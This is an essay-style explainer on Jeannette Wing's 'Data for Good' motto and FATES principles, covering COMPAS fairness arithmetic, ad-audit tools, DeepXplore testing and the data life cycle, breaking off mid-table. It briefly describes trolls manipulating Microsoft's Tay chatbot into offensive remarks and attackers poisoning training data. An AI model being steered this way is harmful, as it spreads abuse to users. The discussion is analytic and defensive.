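# Jeannette Wing on "data for good" and the ethics of data science

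## "Data for good": Wing's aim for Columbia's Data Science Institute

Jeannette M. Wing is a computer scientist at Columbia University in New York. In 2017 she became director of the university's Data Science Institute and made "Data for Good" its motto. Data science is the study of how to get value from data. It draws on computer science, statistics and optimization, and Wing includes the work before and after the analysis, from collecting the data to explaining the results to the people who will use them. The motto is a deliberate pun: Wing wants data scientists to use data responsibly and for society's benefit. Most criticism of such mottos concerns the word "good" and who decides what it covers.

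### Wing's posts and the institute

Wing joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in 1985 and twice headed its computer science department, according to her official biography, Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing*. From 2007 to 2010 she ran the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, where she oversaw federal funding of academic computer science. From 2013 to 2017 she was a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research. Lee Bollinger, then Columbia's president, announced her move in a letter of May 1, 2017, *Jeannette Wing Appointed Avanessians Director of Columbia's Data Science Institute*, and she was to start in early July. In *Jeannette Wing Appointed Executive Vice President for Research*, Bollinger promoted her to oversee research across the university from September 1, 2021, a post she still holds.

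The institute predates the motto "data for good." Columbia's engineering school launched it in July 2012 as part of a New York City program to expand applied science campuses, according to *Data for Good*, an interview with Wing (Hvala, 2017). By the time of the interview, Columbia had made it a university-level center, Wing reported to the president, and more than 200 faculty members were affiliated with it. Two years later, the number was over 300, from 12 schools, according to the abstract of a conference talk by Wing, also titled *Data for Good* (Wing, 2019). The institute now has more than 400 affiliated faculty members, and Garud Iyengar is its director.

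### Training data, algorithms and models

Much of the debate about responsible data science concerns machine learning. A court might use machine learning, for example, to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. It would start with records of past defendants, called the training data. Each record holds features, such as age, charge and number of earlier arrests, and an outcome, which is whether the person came back.

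A machine-learning algorithm searches a family of candidate formulas for one whose outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. In a common version, it looks for the formula f that minimizes the average penalty over n records, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the features of person i, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, and L is a penalty that grows as the formula's output gets further from that outcome. The resulting formula is the model. A clerk enters a new defendant's features, and the model returns a score.

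Anything that influenced the records also influences the score. If police arrested people in one neighborhood more often for the same conduct, the count of earlier arrests carries that difference into the score. On its page *Social Justice*, the Columbia Data Science Institute calls it ironic that people build automated systems to escape the biases of human judges, then fit them to those judges' past decisions. Bias here means unfair treatment of a group, not the statistical error of an estimator.

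Someone also had to choose which outcome to predict. Missing a court date, being arrested again, and endangering the public are different outcomes. More data will improve predictions of any of them, but it won't settle which one the court should use to decide whether a person goes to jail.

### Two senses of "good"

Wing explained the motto "data for good" in 2018, in a series of posts on the institute's website. She wrote that data science should serve humanity and society by bettering people's lives and improving relationships among people, organizations and institutions. Together with other disciplines, it should help with "societal grand challenges", and she listed climate change, education, energy, the environment, healthcare, inequality and social justice. The motto plays on two meanings of "good", the purpose of the work and the way it is done. For the second, Wing used the acronym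 FATES, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics, and safety and security.

Wing's motto asks for both a good purpose and responsible handling of data, and a project can have one without the other. A hospital studying an urgent disease might leak its patients' records, and an advertiser might handle data responsibly but use it to sell people something they would be better off without. Wing gave her reason for asking for both in the opening post of the series, where she wrote that data science "will drive our cars, treat disease, and keep us safe", but that the same capabilities risk biased, inappropriate or unintended action. She presents the benefits as certain and the harms as a risk, a distinction that critics of the field would dispute.

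Wing told Hvala that it is better to consider legal, social, cultural and philosophical questions "as—not after—we invent new technology". She used the same phrase in the 2019 talk, but referred to "humanistic perspectives" instead of listing the questions. In the abstract of another talk, also called *Data for Good*, she said that ethicists, social scientists and humanists should work with engineers during design rather than after a system is in use.

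The court example shows why it would matter when a philosopher joins a project. By the time a risk model is running, somebody has already picked the outcome to predict and the records to learn from, and the court may have arranged its procedures around the score. A philosopher involved from the start can ask whether a missed court date is a good enough reason to hold anyone, rather than just proposing a different threshold or a warning label later.

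Wing thought a university was the right place to do this. She told Hvala that companies often rush to get technology to consumers and do not think comprehensively about its effects on society, whereas academics can examine it from every side before it is released. She had just left Microsoft, so she knew the pressure firsthand. But she was also a new director describing the advantages of her new employer. And a university can examine a technology before release only if it builds the technology itself or the company developing it gives it access.

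One of the institute's programs under the motto adds ethics modules to existing undergraduate computer science courses, beginning with Machine Learning, Human Computer Interaction, and Networks and Crowds. This applies Wing's view of timing to teaching, since students meet the ethical questions in the course where they learn the technique. In one research project, a team from social work, nursing and data science set out to design an AI system that detects and assesses the risk of child abuse and neglect. In another, master's students built a cost-benefit model of efforts to prevent violence in Baltimore, Chicago and New York. The institute describes the aims of this work and the disciplines involved, which is evidence that the collaboration Wing wanted took place, but not that the work improved anyone's life.

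In 2026, after the end of Wing's directorship, the Columbia Data Science Institute still calls Data for Good its guiding principle, on an "About" page that now uses the phrase "data science and AI" throughout. Besides ethical and responsible application, the institute's definition of the motto now includes a commitment to ensuring that the data itself is "accurate, reliable, and fit for purpose". The addition is sensible, but it moves the motto a little further toward quality control and away from the question of which purposes are good.

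### Green's objection

Critics have pressed hardest on that question. Ben Green, then a doctoral candidate in applied mathematics at Harvard, took it up in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019), a paper for a workshop on AI for social good. He criticized the field as a whole, arguing that computer scientists who wanted to do good had scarcely discussed what "good" entails and relied on vague notions of which aspects of society are good or bad. He also argued that they rarely considered what kind of social change an algorithm would bring about.

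Green makes the full argument in a longer essay, *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), which he kept revising after first posting it. He uses "political" to mean whatever affects who gets what in a society, including rights and status, not party politics. He says data scientists work with rough equations such as "crime is bad" and "poverty is bad", which nearly everyone can accept, but the projects labeled "data for good" differ in their aims. Some aim to make police more accountable and to promote alternatives to prison, while others predict and classify crimes to help police investigate. Green criticizes this breadth, writing that "when the movement encompasses everything, it stands for nothing."

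Green's main example is a center for AI and society at the University of Southern California. One of its projects began by studying extremist organizations such as ISIS and moved on to street gangs, and its only publication was a paper on classifying gang crimes in Los Angeles. The researchers relied on the Los Angeles Police Department's gang data, which Green calls notoriously biased. He points out that many people in the affected neighborhoods would consider the result harmful. *No, AI is not for social good*, a VentureBeat opinion article from the same year (2019), cites Green on this project and criticizes Facebook, Google and Microsoft for treating work on energy, health or criminal justice as enough to make a project good. The same criticism could be made of Wing's list of grand challenges, because it is a list of topics, and people on opposite sides of a dispute about energy or inequality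 could both claim to be working on it.

Green's other complaint is that data scientists approach society the way a greedy algorithm approaches a problem. A greedy algorithm always takes the step that gives the largest immediate improvement. It can miss a better solution, just as a hiker in fog who always walks uphill may end up on a hillock with a mountain behind it. Green thinks data scientists similarly take an institution as it is and make it run somewhat better.

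Green uses bail as his example. Many American courts require defendants to pay money to stay out of jail before trial, which is hard on the poor. Data scientists, among others, proposed replacing the payment with a model that predicts who will miss court or be arrested again. An alternative was to end both cash bail and pretrial detention. Green sees these proposals as having different goals. People who favor the model accept that courts should jail some defendants before trial and want a better way of choosing them, while people who favor abolition reject the practice. Measuring the model's accuracy cannot settle that disagreement. Some reformers changed sides. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed risk assessment tools, declared that they could no longer be part of its solution.

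Wing's demand for responsible use answers much of the charge of vagueness, because it sets specific tests that a project can fail. An outsider can ask whether a bail model treats groups fairly, whether a defendant can learn how the court arrived at the score, and who is responsible when the score is wrong. But these questions are about how to build and run the model. Green argues that a risk assessment could meet every goal of accuracy and fairness and still do harm, because it lends legitimacy to an unjust practice and makes larger reforms harder. He also doubts that principles change conduct without enforcement, and cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers their profession's code of ethics had no effect on their behavior.

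Wing's view about timing gets closer to the political question. If social scientists and humanists are involved when a project begins, one of them can ask whether it should go ahead. But her formula gives neither them nor the people whom the system will score any power to stop it. It also assumes that there will be an invention. The institute goes further on its own *Data for Good* page, where it predicts that "data science will be at the heart of addressing these challenges". Green rejects that presumption. He would have people compare a data science project with other reforms, including ones that involve no computing, as well as with leaving things as they are. The two positions conflict on this point, and the responsible-use half of the motto does not resolve the conflict.

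Green's argument also has weaknesses. His comparison with greedy algorithms works best when someone can see all the options, and in politics nobody can. He concedes in a footnote that the best solution is rarely achievable, or even definable. A defendant released this month because of a better procedure has benefited, whatever happens to the larger reform. To show that the bolder bail reform was achievable, Green cites a national poll in which 46% of voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. But supporters of risk assessment also wanted to end cash bail, so this result doesn't show more support for abolition than for risk assessment. The other poll he cites is more relevant. It found that 71% of voters in New York State supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies, but it leaves out violent cases, where the disagreement is sharpest.

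Green accepts that data scientists will hold different political views and wants them to argue about those views openly. He does not ask for an official definition of "good". An institute with hundreds of affiliates, from physicists to social workers, could have that argument under Wing's motto, though the motto does not require it.

### The New York center

Wing has also worked on these matters for government. In May 2018, New York City appointed her to a task force (Columbia Science Commits, 2018) to develop a process for reviewing the city's use of automated decision systems. Her newest public role concerns far more powerful systems. On November 10, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research and named Wing and Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, as its interim directors.

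Binghamton University, part of the state university system, hosts the center. According to the fullest account, the local news report *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), more than 80 scientists will take part while remaining at their home institutions around the state. They will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced AI models independently of the companies that make them, and develop measurements and standards for researchers and policymakers. The questions include whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

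Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave the center $30 million, and the state university system put in an initial $25 million for research. The center will get computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private initiative whose board includes Wing. The launch came weeks before new New York State rules take effect in January 2027. Large developers of advanced AI will have to publish safety frameworks, and developers covered by the law will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

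Commenting on the appointment, Wing stressed the need to protect individuals and society so that the technology "will do no harm", according to Keswani (2026) in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, an article in Columbia's student newspaper. In 2018, she had similarly explained "safe", in the responsible-use half of her motto, as "do no harm".

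The center's work only partly fits Wing's view about timing. She thought humanistic questions should not have to wait until a system was built, but independent testers usually receive a model that a company has already built. The center's research program also includes work that applies earlier. It covers formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a system satisfies a stated property and have long been one of Wing's specialties, as well as the mathematical limits of AI. Engineers can use such proofs while they are still designing a system, provided that somebody has first decided which property is worth proving.

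## FATES: six properties of responsible data use

Wing explained the responsible-use half of her motto letter by letter in *FATES Elaborated*, a 2018 post on Columbia University's website. The first three letters came from FAT/ML, the annual workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that computer scientists and social scientists had held since 2014. Microsoft Research's *FATE* group in New York added an E for ethics, and Wing added the S for safety and security. She wrote that she did not know whether the six properties "capture everything", and that they overlap, since transparency can make a system safer and accountability can make it fairer.

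Companies, research institutions and public bodies were publishing similar lists at the time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared these guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. FATES covers all five, though Wing puts privacy under ethics. The guidelines differed on what the principles meant and how to carry them out, and such differences can be serious, as they are for fairness.

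### Fairness

Wing defines fairness as using models to make unbiased decisions or predictions. She looks for bias at each stage from data to decision. Data collectors may sample people unfairly or choose the wrong features to record. The data may also reflect someone's prejudice, such as that of racist loan officers. Wing expects biased data to produce a biased model, which in turn produces biased outcomes, but she is less sure about the algorithm. She asked researchers to be clearer about whether they were calling the data, the algorithm, the model or the outcome unfair.

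Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida, where officials relied on the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

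| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders scored as higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders scored as low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored as higher risk who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the first two rows. Northpointe replied that the third row was the right test and that a high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both had their numbers right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that a tool that passes Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates.

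The proof takes only a few steps. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and let FNR be the false negative rate. The tool then correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

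FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, but that 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend. Among 1,000 people in the group with the lower base rate, 300 reoffend and the tool flags 195 of them. Since only 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 325 people, 130 of them wrongly, or 19% of the 700 who do not reoffend. Among 1,000 people in the other group, it correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 217 of the remaining 500, or 43%. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high score in the group with the higher base rate, even though a high score is equally reliable in both.

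In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable as long as the scores were equally reliable. A court can still choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that to equalize the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. With different cutoffs, though, a court would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

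This choice matters most to people who would not have reoffended. Suppose a court gives a long sentence to everyone above the cutoff and a short one to everyone else. Among non-reoffenders, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences.

The data also have problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had assembled the records incorrectly, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction changes the positive predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova raised the deeper problem that the records show arrests, not crimes. Police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national statistics she cited. If they catch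 a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, every row of the table is unreliable.

Wing's post accurately reports the impossibility result in one sentence and describes both notions of fairness as reasonable. But her definition remains incomplete, because "unbiased" can mean either of two things that a court usually cannot achieve together. She also notes that replacing human judges with a model removes the differences between judges, so even a biased model applies its bias uniformly. That could still leave a defendant worse off if they would otherwise have come before a fair judge.

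### Whether an algorithm can be biased

Wing wrote that algorithms are in principle no more biased than a procedure for sorting or searching a list. Learning algorithms differ from such procedures in ways that weaken the comparison. Any two correct sorting algorithms put the same list of distinct numbers in the same order, but two learning algorithms usually produce different models from the same records, and there is no answer key for deciding which model is correct. An algorithm that minimizes the average error also gives little weight to small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the records, a model can be wrong about most of the group's members and still have a low average error.

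Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the opposing case in her 2021 essay *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, where she called it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Her examples of design choices that can hurt underrepresented groups include how long engineers train a model and whether they use differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals.

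Some of the evidence comes from an earlier experiment on pruning, in which engineers delete most of the connections in a neural network so that it can run on a phone. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity had blond hair. Deleting 95% of the connections barely lowered accuracy, from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the networks wrongly labeled people blond rose, in relative terms, by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%.

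Those percentages make the effect on men sound larger than it was. Their false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, still far below the women's rate of about 4.4%. The results by age are better evidence. Before pruning, the false positive rate was 3.2% for people the dataset did not label as young and 2.6% for those it did. Pruning widened the gap to about 4.3% against 2.7%. The training data stayed the same, so the design choice caused the change, although it might have mattered less with more balanced data.

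Wing anticipated part of this when, right after comparing algorithms to sorting, she conceded that a programmer may have to encode priorities, which can reflect the programmer's bias or an employer's values. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper that separates several meanings of "algorithm" and "bias", also concludes that bias can come from algorithm design and model building as well as from data. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to fix the data or the design. The early research Wing mentions tries to remove bias from data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, which summarizes Hooker's argument, this works only if engineers know in advance which personal attributes matter and have labeled them completely. They rarely do, and changing the design can be less work.

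### Accountability and transparency

Wing defines accountability as assigning responsibility "to someone or something" for a judgment made by a machine. Her example shows how hard that can be. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) presents AdFisher, a tool that runs controlled experiments on online advertising with simulated users. In May 2014, AdFisher launched 1,000 simulated users and randomly set the gender on their Google ad settings page, half to female and half to male. All visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected the ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* site.

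The male users saw ads from a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+" 1,852 times, and the female users 318 times. A model trained on the ads of 900 users could guess the gender setting of the other 100 with 93% accuracy, which would almost never happen by chance. But the result depended heavily on two ads from one company. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, those ads appeared only 48 times, always to male users, and the overall difference was no longer statistically significant.

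The experiment showed that the gender setting changed the ads, but not who was responsible. Wing quotes the researchers' possible explanations. The advertiser may have asked for men, or Google may have programmed the system to favor them. Google's software may have learned that men clicked on the ad more often, or other advertisers may have outbid the coaching service for women's attention. A hacker could have interfered, or several of these causes could have combined. Someone with access to the companies' records could rule out some of these explanations. Even then, people would have to decide whether a company is to blame for a pattern that its software found in customers' clicks. Holding Wing's "something" responsible doesn't help here, because an algorithm cannot apologize or pay damages.

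Transparency would make such investigations easier. Wing defines it as being open and clear to the end user about how an outcome came about. The researchers also used AdFisher to test whether Google's settings page was transparent. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw ads for one rehabilitation center more than 3,300 times, while a control group never saw them. The settings page was supposed to show what Google had inferred about a user, but it showed no interests. The researchers suspected that the center was simply advertising to people who had visited its website, but someone sharing a computer with such a person would still have seen the ads.

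Researchers at Columbia built tools that let users investigate for themselves. One of them, XRay (2014), creates shadow accounts, each holding a different selection of a user's data, such as emails. If an ad keeps appearing only in the accounts that contain a particular email, XRay infers that the email triggered it. Datta and colleagues objected that XRay finds correlations, not causes. According to Wing, its successor, Sunlight (2015), does establish causes, with a stated level of statistical confidence. She suggested that auditors could use such tools to check whether companies keep to their privacy policies.

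In a 2016 article with Yuri Gurevich and Efim Hudis, Wing used the term "inverse privacy" for information about us that others hold but we cannot access. A supermarket, for instance, may have a better record of what a customer bought last year than the customer does. The article proposes that whoever collects the data share it with the people it describes. Wing found some support for this in the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to see their data and take it elsewhere.

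The same law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2018 Wing could say only that the phrase suggested some kind of justification. The EU Court of Justice settled much of its meaning on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the credit agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

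The ruling also eases a difficulty that Wing raised when she wrote that deep neural networks produce amazing results "without a clue as to why". A company can find out whether a higher income would have changed a credit decision without understanding the network, just by running the model again with a higher income. One such comparison would not reveal everything that influenced the score, however.

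### Ethics

Wing divides ethics into two parts. One is collecting and using data ethically and with respect for privacy, including asking what data a project needs and what it will use them for. The other is the ethical decisions that automated systems will make. Her example is a self-driving car that must either run over a pedestrian in a crosswalk or swerve and kill people standing on the corner. She says such dilemmas have no right answer. That goes too far, since disagreement about an answer does not prove there isn't one. But she is right that engineers cannot avoid the question, because a manufacturer must set a policy in advance for every car it sells, rather than make one decision in a fraction of a second as a human driver does.

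Wing's other example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Internet trolls got it to repeat offensive remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its release. Wing used the episode to ask how far people should trust a chatbot that gives medical advice, and whether its makers have a duty to remind users that they are talking to a machine. She cited the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's proposal that an AI system must always disclose that it is not human.

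Some lawmakers have since adopted that idea. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, to remind users that they are talking to AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. A patient cannot judge from any of these notices whether a chatbot's medical advice is good.

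### Safety and security

Wing's S stands for both safety, which requires a system to cope with unpredictable conditions, and security, which requires it to cope with adversarial ones. Rain may hide a lane marking from a self-driving car, but an attacker may look for the one marking whose absence makes the car swerve. Tests on typical roads can therefore miss the failures an attacker wants to cause. Attackers can also tamper with the training data to corrupt the model. Tay is another possible example of a security problem.

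Wing points to DeepXplore, a testing tool built largely at Columbia, as a way to find such failures. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried it on 15 neural networks for tasks such as steering cars, recognizing images and detecting malicious software. Testers normally need people to label the right answer for every input. DeepXplore avoids this by comparing networks that do the same job. It might start with a picture of a red car that two networks both classify as a car. It calculates how small changes to the pixels would affect each network, then alters the picture so that one network's confidence that it shows a car stays high while the other's falls. If the two networks then give different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

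The tool also tries to activate neurons (the network's individual computing units) that earlier tests left inactive. Pei and colleagues call the share of neurons activated by a set of tests "neuron coverage". Software tests are usually measured by the share of the code they run, but this measure is of little use for neural networks. In most of the systems the team tested, a single random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

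DeepXplore found thousands of errors, on average one per second on an ordinary laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but turned right, toward the guardrail, when the tool darkened the photograph slightly. Retraining the networks on the inputs it had found improved their accuracy by up to 3%. But the method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data may well share mistakes. Later researchers also doubted the value of neuron coverage. According to *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), high coverage does not show that a set of tests is effective.

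### Mittelstadt's objection to principles

Northpointe and ProPublica could both have endorsed all six FATES properties and still disagreed about COMPAS. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, thinks ethical principles for AI in general allow this kind of disagreement. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued such principles and argued that words like "fair" let people with conflicting views sign the same document, so the conflict emerges only when someone has to build something.

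Medicine also relies on broad principles, but Mittelstadt argues that it has four features that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, while a software company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine has centuries of professional norms. It has tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees. And negligent doctors can lose their licenses. Mittelstadt shares Green's doubt that principles change conduct without enforcement, and cites a review of research that found that codes of conduct work only when an organization builds them into its culture and enforces them.

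Wing's post partly answers this. She acknowledges the conflict over fairness, and AdFisher and DeepXplore are concrete methods that engineers can use to find out whether a system falls short. She also calls for involving ethicists and social scientists from the design stage, but Mittelstadt would reply that this costs money and that companies may drop ethical considerations when they get in the way of profit.

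*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies audit their own systems against their declared principles before releasing them. FATES could serve as the checklist for such an audit, although the auditors would work for the company they were auditing. Mittelstadt goes further and proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with those who build for the public sector. A company that sells risk scores to courts would be an obvious candidate. Wing's post mentions the heavy penalties in European data protection law but proposes no sanction for a data scientist who ignores FATES.

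## Ethics at each step of a data project: "The Data Life Cycle" and the textbook "Data Science in Context"

The FATES list doesn't specify when in a project to check for its six properties. Wing addressed timing in a short essay, "The Data Life Cycle", which she posted on the institute's website in January 2018 and a version of which appeared in the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. The essay describes the stages that data goes through between a sensor or a form and the person who uses the result. According to the abstract on Columbia University's website, Wing claims that data science is "much more than data analysis" (a point already in her definition of the field as getting value from data) and that people need to consider privacy and ethics at every stage.

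The first claim depends on what "value" means. In a companion post, Wing left that to the end user. For a technology company, value might be revenue, which may depend on clicks or on how long people stay on a service. For a scholar it might be a discovery, and for a policymaker "a justification for a policy change". The last example is odd because someone looking for a justification has usually chosen the policy already. Many of the ethical problems arise because the end user is often not the person the data describes.

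### The eight stages

Wing's stages are generation, collection, processing, storage, management, analysis, visualization and interpretation. A 2018 slide by Wing lists them with the note "privacy and ethical concerns throughout". To see what those concerns might be, suppose a company sells wristbands that record heart rate, steps, sleep and location, then sells the records to a life insurer, which uses them to set premiums. One customer is a nurse who works four nights a week and bought the band to train for a race.

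Generation is the step that creates data, here when the band senses a pulse. The nurse thinks of the band as a training aid and may not realize that it also produces data an insurer would pay for. Wing raised this problem in a talk at Georgia Tech, where she warned researchers that companies and other third parties can use such data to their own advantage.

At the collection stage, the company chooses which of this data to keep. It needs the nurse's location to map his runs, but it doesn't need to know where he sleeps. It also decides what to ask his permission for. A line in the terms of service about "improving our products" hardly covers selling his data to an insurer. People who buy fitness trackers are also probably not typical of people who buy life insurance, so the insurer would be using data from one group to set prices for another.

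Processing covers cleaning, formatting, compressing and encrypting the data. The nurse's hospital bans wristbands on the wards, so he leaves his in a locker and the record has four gaps a week. Suppose he walks 12,000 steps during each shift, hardly any before or after it, and 6,000 on each of his three days off. His true average is about 9,400 steps a day. If an engineer fills the gaps with zeros, the average drops to about 2,600, and if the engineer leaves out the working days, it drops to 6,000. Either choice makes him look less active than he is, and few people would think to consult an ethicist about it. The choice would be even easier to overlook if software made it, and Wing proposed in *Ten Research Challenge Areas in Data Science* (2020) that software take over the tedious early stages.

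At the storage step, the company has to decide how long to keep the records and how well to protect them, since a thief could use them to learn when the nurse's home is empty. Management means organizing the data, linking it to other data and controlling who can use it, so it includes the sale to the insurer. The company might remove names first, but the insurer could probably still identify its customers by matching the places where wearers regularly sleep to its list of customer addresses. The nurse may be unable to see the full record himself, a situation Wing had called inverse privacy.

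In the analysis stage, the insurer fits a model that predicts who will die early. If irregular sleep is associated with early death in the records, the insurer will in effect charge the nurse more for working nights. A wheelchair user who records almost no steps might fare even worse.

Visualization turns the model's output into something people can take in quickly. An underwriter might see a dial that is green up to 69 and red from 70, although the difference between a 69 and a 71 is within the model's margin of error. In the last stage, interpretation, someone explains what the result means. The underwriter may conclude that people with low step counts are making themselves ill, when many of them walk little because they were already ill.

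This example supports Wing's second claim. The missing consent, the zeros and the matching of addresses all come before anyone fits a model, so someone reviewing only the algorithm would miss them. But every question so far assumes that the project will go ahead. None of the eight stages includes deciding whether premiums should depend on exercise at all.

### What the sequence leaves out

The National Academies' *Empowering the Defense Acquisition Workforce to Improve Mission Outcomes Using Data Science* (2021), which advised the US Defense Department on how its purchasing staff could use data science, reproduced Wing's diagram along with similar ones. The study committee found that these diagrams put too little emphasis on the initial question and the people involved, and that they don't show how analysts return to earlier stages to correct mistakes. The committee's own cycle begins with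 a question and ends with an assessment that can start another round. It puts people at the center and makes them responsible for minimizing harm.

The loops would help an analyst at the insurer who notices the nurse's strange weeks and has to go back and ask how the gaps were handled. Starting with a question is of limited help, because the committee checks whether the question is well posed and whether data can answer it, and "Do step counts predict early death?" passes both tests.

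Christine Borgman, who studies scientific data at the University of California, Los Angeles, was more concerned with what happens to data at the end of a project. Her essay *The Lives and After Lives of Data* (2019), published in the same issue as Wing's, contrasts linear life cycles, in which data has a beginning and an end, with the circular ones common among librarians and archivists, in which old data becomes material for new research. Borgman cites Wing's as a linear model and says that if data exists only from generation to interpretation, it consists of "ephemeral objects produced for a specific purpose", which people can throw away afterward.

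That is fine for data that somebody can produce again, such as by rerunning a simulation. But nobody can repeat the 2010 census or photograph last night's sky. Borgman's main example is astronomy. Harvard kept about half a million glass photographic plates of the sky, taken over more than a century, while many plates elsewhere went into the trash once digital cameras arrived. A project to digitize Harvard's plates began in 2005, and astronomers can now compare new surveys with them. The teams running the Hubble and Chandra space telescopes reported that more papers came from their archives than from new observations. Managers of a large survey telescope then under construction in Chile set aside more than half of a $1 billion budget for data management.

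Borgman is a little hard on Wing, because Wing's cycle includes storage and management, and Wing does not tell anyone to discard data after interpreting it. Still, the cycle has no stage for reuse or disposal, and both matter to the nurse. His trouble comes from reuse, since the company recorded the data for training and the insurer used it for pricing. In *From Data Creator to Data Reuser* (2024), Borgman and the computer scientist Paul Groth later examined the distance between the people who create data and the people who reuse it. In the nurse's case, that distance means nobody at the insurer knows that a zero means a wristband was in a locker.

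At the disposal stage, the nurse can close his account and the company can delete his records, but the insurer still has its copy and a model fitted to it. Borgman recognizes that some sensitive data "should be destroyed regularly due to privacy and ethics risks", but her distinction between repeatable and unrepeatable data doesn't help identify it. The nurse's heartbeats from last March are as unrepeatable as the night sky of 1900, and medical researchers might well want them. Someone has to weigh that possible use against the risk to him, and Borgman offers no rule for doing so. She calls finding principles for what to keep, and for how long, "the challenge of our day".

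In 2020, the statistician Victoria Stodden proposed a different use for the life cycle. Data science cuts across university departments, which hire, examine and award degrees separately, and she wanted the life cycle to help organize it as a discipline with its own journals, an agreed curriculum and standards for reproducing results. Wing's sequence doesn't include such standards. It ends when a user understands the result, so an insurer could complete all eight stages without letting a regulator or an outside statistician rerun the analysis.

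### The checklist in "Data Science in Context"

Wing returned to these problems in a textbook, *Data Science in Context*, published in 2022. Her co-authors were Alfred Spector, a visiting scholar at MIT who had worked at Google; Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and co-author of a best-selling AI textbook; and Chris Wiggins, an applied mathematician at Columbia. They worked through six applications, including protein folding and the prediction of Covid-19 deaths, and drew from them a checklist called the Analysis Rubric. Spector told MIT that Wing worked closely with him on the rubric and recognized that it would be one of the book's most important contributions.

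The checklist has seven elements, which the four authors explained in an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The right-hand column applies them to the invented insurer.

| Element | What a team should ask | The fitness-tracker project |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Can we obtain, clean, protect, share and delete the data properly? | Did wearers agree to the sale, and can they take their data back? |
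| Technical approach | Is there a method that gives useful results? | Do steps and sleep improve on predictions from age and smoking? |
| Dependability | Are the privacy and security risks acceptable, and can the system cope with change and abuse? | What if customers strap their bands to their dogs? |
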